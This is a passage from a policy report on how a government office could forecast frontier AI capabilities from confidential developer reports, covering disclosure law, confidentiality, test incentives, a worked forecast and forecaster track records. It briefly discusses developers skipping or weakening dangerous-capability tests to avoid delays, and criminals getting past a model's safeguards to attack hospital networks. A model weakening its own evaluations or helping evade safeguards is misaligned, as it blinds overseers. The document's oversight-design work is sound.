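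Competitors that exchange plans may break antitrust law, since doing so can help them coordinate. Reporting separately to a government avoids this problem unless officials pass the figures on. Even publishing a total can reveal a company's figure. If only Halden and one rival reported, each could subtract its own figure from the total to learn the other's. US antitrust agencies used to treat an exchange of certain industry data as normally safe if a third party ran it, the data were more than three months old and at least five companies took part, with none supplying more than a quarter of any figure. They withdrew that guidance in 2023, but it is still a sensible starting point for deciding which totals to publish.

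The burden on companies should be modest. The official estimate for the proposed 2024 US rule works out at about 330 hours a year for each of 15 companies. Even ten times as much work would occupy fewer than two full-time employees at each company. ARI would also limit its scheme to developers that have started a training run of at least 10^26 FLOP and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The larger burden is likely to be engineers' time in the first few months, while the company sets up its logs.

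Companies also fear that their reports will help people sue them. Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026), in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, warn that courts and regulators may compare AI disclosures with what a company has told investors, customers and the public. A company can avoid much of this risk by telling everyone the same thing, which would also improve the forecast. The law could also bar private litigants from using the confidential filing as evidence. But it shouldn't protect the company from liability for conduct that people can prove with other evidence.

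Finally, companies may argue that a reporting law violates their right to free speech, as xAI has done over California's training data law. American courts are usually more willing to let governments require plain commercial facts than opinions. In 2024, a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the Constitution by making social media companies report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech. A law that requires a company to report FLOP, dates and test scores is therefore more likely to survive a challenge than one that requires it to explain its views on catastrophic risk. Keeping the answers confidential also weakens the argument that the government is forcing a company to address the public.

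### Keeping the answers confidential

A promise of confidentiality needs legal backing, because journalists, campaigners and competitors can request government records. The US Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In 2019 the Supreme Court held that the exemption covers at least information that a company normally keeps private and gives to the government under an assurance of privacy. ARI would rely on such exemptions and require security to match the sensitivity of each filing. A law exempting these reports by name would protect them more reliably, since officials wouldn't have to defend each refusal separately.

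Inside the government, the office should let only a short list of named people see the reports, and record who opens each file. It should also bar these people from working for a competing developer for a period after they leave.

A developer will give a forecasting office more careful estimates if it knows that the figures won't be used in a copyright dispute or a contract negotiation. The office should publish a list of permitted uses, such as forecasting and preparing defences, and share a company's figures for other purposes only with the company's consent. These rules need an exception for emergencies. ARI would require examiners to report any imminent risk of severe harm immediately, and no confidentiality rule should stop them.

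The questions themselves don't need to be secret. Publishing them would let outside experts point out badly worded questions or missing tests. In a September 2026 coalition letter, ARI (2026) urged President Trump to publish the voluntary framework under which the government reviews frontier models. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) quotes ARI's argument that the framework doesn't work "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook".

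### The incentive to test less

Suppose Halden is considering a new test of its model's hacking ability. The results would be worth $10 million to the company, but it sees a 30% chance that they would alarm the government enough to delay the model, which would cost Halden $50 million. The expected cost of a delay is $15 million, so Halden would lose $5 million on average by running the test. A company that reasons this way will skip the test, leaving the government without the information it would have provided.

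One remedy is to require the test. If auditors would notice half of all skipped tests, a fine of more than $10 million would make testing cheaper than skipping the test. But a company could comply by testing badly, perhaps with poor tools and only one attempt per task. The government would have to specify the tools and budget, and repeat some tests itself. It would also have to update the list of required tests regularly, since this year's list won't cover abilities nobody has thought of yet.

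Another remedy is to protect companies that report bad news. American aviation has long done this for pilots, who can report safety problems to NASA. NASA removes their names, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise them for unintentional violations that they report promptly. NASA itself has no power to punish anyone. An AI forecasting office could likewise be separate from the regulator that decides whether to block a model.

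ARI would punish companies for knowingly false statements and for failing to keep required records, but never for a truthful disclosure alone. It would also protect companies that correct their own mistakes in good faith. Under that rule, Anthropic would have faced no penalty for its incomplete search of its transcripts, because it found and disclosed the incident it had missed.

Even with this remedy, reporting bad news can hurt a company. Under ARI's plan, a filing can lead to stricter reporting duties, and a model that crosses a danger threshold triggers whatever response the company's safety framework requires. Halden might still lose its $50 million, and it should if the model is dangerous. Punishing only knowingly false reports also gives executives a reason not to find out whether a figure is right. A better rule would require a senior officer to certify that the company took reasonable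 steps to check its figures, and would penalise reckless certifications as well as dishonest ones.

Dean and Larsen suggest including compute disclosures initially in the safety framework that SB 53 requires, and later in financial filings, where false figures bring real liability. They expect chief executives and boards would then check the figures closely to make sure the company wasn't lying.

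The best approach is to require a short list of tests, protect truthful reports about everything else, and penalize dishonest or reckless filings. If a developer skips a required test, forecasters can assume that its model would have matched the best result from any comparable company, which gives developers even less reason to avoid learning what their models can do.

### Voluntary publication or mandatory confidential reports

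IFP and ARI both want more information about the automation of AI research, but they disagree about who should receive it and whether the law should require it.

IFP wants companies to publish most technical measurements voluntarily, so that outside experts can build models, find mistakes and compare forecasts. It describes this as a return to an older norm of openness, citing examples such as the detailed scaling laws Google published in 2022, and hopes that employees and industry bodies will press companies to restore that norm. Under its proposal, companies would share some particularly sensitive facts only with the government, and disclosure would be compulsory only for matters such as risk management and incidents. One of IFP's general tests for policy in this area is that a measure shouldn't create a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse.

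ARI argues that reports must be mandatory and uniform because the most important evidence comes from internal use, which companies have good reason to keep private. Most of this evidence would go only to the government, which would publish totals for the industry. Companies would have to publish summaries of only their safety, evaluation and oversight work, which ARI considers less commercially sensitive and more useful to the public.

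The record of voluntary disclosure supports ARI's position. CSET found in January 2026 that evidence on the automation of AI research depended almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Companies also became much less willing to file reports for the Foundation Model Transparency Index between 2024 and 2025. Anthropic's redactions suggest that even a company willing to give outsiders access may consider much of the most informative evidence too valuable to publish.

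IFP's approach lets more people check what developers report. A confidential report may reach only a handful of officials, and nobody outside that group can correct them if they misread it. Thousands of people can examine a published figure, including researchers at other companies who would recognise an implausible one. Publication also makes it harder for a government to exaggerate or ignore what it has learned.

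The better choice therefore depends partly on the government. A country with a skilled, well-funded forecasting office gains more from confidential reports than one whose only AI specialist has several other jobs. The two approaches can also be combined. Developers could file a few figures confidentially every quarter and publish each one a year later unless they can show that it would still help a competitor.

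## Combining the reports into a forecast

An official can turn a developer's answers into a forecast by making a separate estimate from each kind of evidence, correcting each estimate for known faults, averaging them and working out how far off the result could be. For example, the government wants to predict how Halden's current model, which is partway through reinforcement learning, will score on a set of hard programming tasks at release.

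### A worked case

The compute-based estimate is 44%, from the earlier example in which Halden's previous model solved 20% of the tasks.

Another estimate comes from versions of the model that Halden saved during reinforcement learning. They scored 31%, 38% and 45% as the compute for this stage doubled twice, and Halden plans two more doublings. A straight line through the percentages would eventually pass 100%, so the forecaster converts each score p to log-odds:

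> log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

A score of 50% has log-odds of zero, and higher scores have positive log-odds. Each doubling added about 0.3 to the log-odds, so two more doublings would bring the score to 60%.

However, a tenth of the questions were in the training data, and the model answers 95% of those correctly. If c is its score on the other questions, then:

> 0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × c = 60%

This makes c about 56%. Correcting each saved version's score before extending the trend is slightly better, and gives 57% if all three versions answered 95% of the copied questions correctly.

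The forecaster then averages the two estimates in log-odds, with a weight of 0.4 on compute and 0.6 on the saved versions. The log-odds of 44% are −0.24 and those of 56% are 0.24:

> 0.4 × (−0.24) + 0.6 × 0.24 ≈ 0.05

This converts back to a score of about 51%. Averaging the percentages directly would give the same answer here, but not for very low or high scores. With the same weights, estimates of 2% and 20% average to 13% as percentages and 8% in log-odds. Log-odds suit tests that models are only beginning to pass, because a rise from 2% to 4% counts as almost as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Forecasters should avoid estimates of exactly 0% or 100%, whose log-odds are infinite and would override all other evidence.

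The weights should be based on each method's past errors. If the errors are independent, each method's best weight is proportional to one divided by the square of its typical error. A weight of 0.4 on compute-based forecasts and 0.6 on forecasts from saved versions would be right if the former had typically missed by 11 percentage points and the latter by 9. An office with no record of past errors can start with equal weights. The choice matters little when the estimates are this close, since any weight on compute between 0.2 and 0.6 gives a forecast of 49% to 54%.

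If the two errors were independent, the combined forecast would typically miss by seven points. They probably aren't, because a change in Halden's training plan could make both estimates wrong in the same direction. With a correlation of 0.5, the typical error is about 8.5 points. An 80% range extends about 1.28 times that far on each side, so the forecast is:

> The forecast score is 51%, with an 80% chance of a score between 40% and 62%, if Halden completes its planned training and the test settings stay the same.

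The official can also use the typical error to estimate the chance that the model's score will pass the threshold at which the government would act. If that threshold is 60%, the chance is about 15%.

### A new training focus or a suspicious compute figure

Suppose Halden also reports that it will use much more of its remaining reinforcement learning compute on programming. If it made this change before the last saved version, the trend already includes some of the effect, and adding the full effect would count that part twice. If the change is still to come, the forecaster can check how far Halden's earlier models beat the trend after similar changes. If they beat it by 0.4 in log-odds, adding 0.4 raises the forecast from 51% to 61%. If there is only an even chance that Halden will carry out the plan, adding 0.2 instead gives 56%.

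A compute figure can also fail its cross-check. Halden reports 3 × 10^26 FLOP for pretraining, but its chips and dates might imply twice that. With the higher figure, the compute-based estimate rises from 44% to 49% and the combined forecast from 51% to 53%. If the official instead keeps Halden's figure but halves the weight of the compute-based estimate, the combined forecast is 54%.

These changes are small, but the mismatch also casts doubt on the saved versions' scores, because they came from the same company. The official should rerun one or two of those versions. Until Halden explains the difference, the official could assume errors 50% larger, which widens the range to 35–67%.

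### From a test score to help for an attacker

The cyber agency cares more about whether criminals could use a model to break into hospitals than about how well it writes programs. Several things must be true for a high score to lead to that harm. The probabilities below are invented, and each is conditional on the statements above it being true.

| Statement | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
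| The model can break into a well-defended simulated network | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| It can do the same to a real hospital's network | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Criminals can afford it and get past its safeguards | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| They couldn't have done as well with other tools | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| All four | 0.7% | 6% | 24% |

The highest answer is more than 30 times the lowest. Raising the programming score from 40% to 62% might raise the probability in the first row from 35% to 65%, but that would raise the central answer only from 4% to 8%. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from the later steps, which have much less data.

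A survey of 421 people interested in AI suggests that forecasters find this step harder. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their predictions with what happened. Their median forecasts were close on most of the five benchmarks, but they gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from medium to high, which it did. Many argued that models would struggle to invent new kinds of threat, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But they underestimated the possibility that the rating would rise because a model gave meaningful help to people with basic training. This is one case, and OpenAI was rating its own models, so it is weaker evidence than a measured outcome would be.

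A government can measure help to attackers more directly with a randomised trial. It could ask people of similar skill to break into a simulated network, and give the model to half of them. Such a trial has to be large. If 12 of 30 people succeed with the model and six of 30 without it, the model seems to add 20 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to 43. With 300 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval narrows to about 13 to 27. The agency would no longer have to guess whether the model adds anything to existing tools, but it would still have to judge how much a real hospital differs from the simulation.

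### How accurate forecasts of AI progress have been

Most recent forecasts of AI progress have been too low. The longest record comes from a 2022 tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting world events). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. For three AI benchmarks and the date of AI's first gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

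Between April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked a different panel to forecast the length of the longest software tasks that models would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median expert forecast of 3.4 hours. METR measured 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, before the survey closed.

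AI progress in mathematics surprised forecasters most. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median forecast was that AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

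Some forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, described extremely fast progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later revised this to about 75%. At 75% of the pace, something the scenario placed 12 months away would take 16 months.

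| Forecasters | Question | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI reaches gold-medal level at the Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% chance | It did | Too slow |
| Experts, 2022 | Same question | 8.6% chance | It did | Too slow |
| AI researchers, 2024 | AI solves a major open maths problem | About 2054 | 2026 | Too slow |
| 2025 survey | FrontierMath (hard maths) | 40% | 40.7% | Almost none |
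| 2025 survey | Cybench (hacking challenges) | 62% | 82% | Too slow |
| 2025 survey | OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% | Too slow |
| 2025 survey | SWE-Bench Verified (programming) | 88% | 80.9% | Too fast |
| 2025 survey | Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too slow |
| *AI 2027* | Pace of progress | 100% | About 75% | Too fast |

Todd gives two reasons for having underestimated progress. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also didn't fully appreciate that a benchmark score can double from 2% to 4% as easily as from 10% to 20%. Working in log-odds largely avoids the second mistake.

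Forecasters overestimate some technologies. In the 2022 tournament, they expected cheaper green hydrogen and far more carbon capture than there was by 2024. An office therefore shouldn't raise all its AI forecasts by a fixed amount. But if its own last 40 results averaged 0.2 above its forecasts in log-odds, it could add only half of that, in case the pattern doesn't continue. Halden's forecast would then rise from 51% to 54%.

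The tournament results also support starting with a simple trend. Individual forecasters did not beat an algorithm that extended the current trend, partly because many questions concerned slow-changing figures or unlikely events that never happened. The median of many people's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not clearly beat the trend either. An office should have several analysts make forecasts independently, take the median, and ask for a written reason whenever the median is far from the trend.

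### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems can now do some of this work. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a contest run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, in which ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points a question. The difference was far too small to rule out chance (p = 0.935). A year earlier, the professionals had led by 20 points. On a yes-or-no question, a lead of 20 points means giving about 22% more probability to what happened, such as 61% instead of 50%, and a lead of 0.26 points means giving about a quarter of one per cent more.

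Professionals still took the top four places when Wilson ranked people and AI systems individually, and the contest's questions covered subjects such as elections and car sales as well as AI. In another 2026 analysis, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the Forecasting Research Institute reaches a similar conclusion from its own benchmark. Neither result shows that AI systems are as good as people at interpreting a developer's confidential report.

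An office could still run several AI systems on every new report and compare their forecasts with those of its analysts. It should choose a few good systems, because a team of all 274 in the contest trailed the professionals by 12 points. In the spring contest, Metaculus found that teams of two systems did about as well as teams of ten.

The instructions given to the forecasting model matter too. In that contest, Metaculus told its own systems that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo, since the world usually changes slowly. In AI forecasting, that advice would encourage the most common mistake of recent years, which is expecting too little change. The office also shouldn't send Halden's figures to a model run by one of its competitors. An open-weight model on the government's own computers would avoid that leak, though it may forecast less well.

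### Does developers' private data improve forecasts?

No published trial seems to have compared forecasters who had a developer's private data with forecasters who had only public information, so the case for asking developers for this data rests on indirect evidence.

The closest evidence comes from Patel and colleagues, who used early saved versions of one 7-billion-parameter model to predict its final scores on ten multiple-choice tests. Forecasts based on how well the model predicted expert-written solutions, token by token, had an average error of 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.5 for forecasts from compute and 5.9 for forecasts from loss. For a closed model, only the developer can take these token measurements before release. If the same errors applied to Halden, the weighting rule above would give the token measurements about 84% of the weight and compute 16%. But the results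 came from a single small model, and on one of the ten tests the compute forecast was almost exact while the token forecast missed by 6.9 points.

The revenue forecast in the 2025 survey also gives a rough idea of the value of fresh data. The survey gave forecasters a starting figure of $4.7 billion, but the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Epoch AI calculates that tripling the correct figure, at the high end of what many forecasters assumed, would have given $19.2 billion. That would have closed only about a fifth of the gap between the $16 billion forecast and the $30.4 billion outcome. Forecasters missed mainly because revenue grew faster than they expected, which they might have anticipated from a company's plans and recent monthly figures, but not from a more accurate starting figure.

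Missing data can also prevent people from scoring a forecast afterwards. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought no company had trained a model with substantially more compute than GPT-4.5, but they couldn't be sure because companies disclosed so little.

A government could run a proper trial within about a year:

1. Write questions about the scores of models that developers haven't released, with the test settings and dates fixed in advance.
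2. For each question, choose half the forecasters at random to receive the developer's report. Give everyone the same public information and the same amount of time.
3. Give some forecasters only one part of the report, such as compute or saved-version scores, to find out which parts help.
4. Run the same AI systems with and without the report, in separate sessions so that nothing carries over.
5. Compare the errors once the results are known.

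Suppose private data reduces the average error from eight points to six, and the improvement varies by about eight points from question to question. The trial would then need about 125 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Questions about the same model aren't independent, so the trial should cover many models from several companies. Developers could speed it up by supplying old reports and unpublished test results.

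### Staff and costs

In 2023, Mulani and Whittlestone proposed a three-person unit for a voluntary pilot and suggested borrowing its two technical experts from other organisations. That unit would be too small for the full schedule of reports. If 15 developers each trained four frontier models a year and filed seven reports on each model, the office would receive 420 reports a year, and each of the two experts would have to analyse about one every working day. Twelve analysts would each have about six working days per report, enough time to check the figures, question the company and update the forecast.

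At the $350,000 a year that IFP estimates for each technical post, including overheads, twelve analysts would cost $4.2 million. IFP's plan for 184 staff and $84 million covers much more than forecasting:

| Part of the plan for CAISI | Cost a year |
|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5 million |
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million |
| Monitoring AI and running evaluations | $13.7 million |
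| Sharing findings, international standards and work with industry | $10.2 million |
| Computing, contractors, support staff and other costs | About $32 million |

IFP also estimated that a limited version would cost $26 million. CAISI had about $15 million for 2026, and the president requested $27 million for 2027. A team of twelve would take almost a sixth of that request. A small government could start with three or four analysts, cover only the leading developers and rely on an allied country's tests.

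Forecasting teams also face constraints other than money. In November 2026, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described CAISI as tiny, without a permanent leader and no longer publishing its research. The article also reported concerns about the agency's independence, because staff were reporting to the White House. A forecasting team should record each forecast before anyone with a stake in the answer sees it, and publish how accurate its forecasts were, even when the forecasts have to stay secret.

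### Scoring forecasts and dropping questions

For a yes-or-no question, the office can square the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, so lower is better. For an 80% range, it can use:

> score = width of the range + 10 × the distance by which the result fell outside it

If Halden's model scores 58%, the range from 40% to 62% scores 22. A range from 5% to 95% would score 90 because it is so wide, and a range from 50% to 52% would score 62 because it missed by six points. The same formula works for the developers' own predictions.

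The office should also count how often results fall within its forecast ranges. If only 60% fall within ranges that should contain 80%, the ranges need to be about 50% wider. But good scores on such questions don't make someone a reliable judge of distant risks. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's short-term accuracy and their views on long-term dangers.

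To decide which questions to keep asking developers, analysts can redo each forecast, leaving out one item at a time. Halden's forecast would have been 44% without the saved versions' scores, 56% without compute, and 54% without the check for copied questions. Once the model's true score is known, analysts can see which items made the forecast more accurate.

The office should usually stop asking for an item if, in two years, it hasn't changed any forecast by more than, say, two points or moved one across a threshold at which the government would act. It should make an exception for items such as chip numbers, which may never change a forecast directly but which officials need to check the compute figure. It should also keep asking questions such as whether a developer has removed hazardous biology data, because the answer may stay the same for years but a different one could completely change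 a biosecurity forecast.
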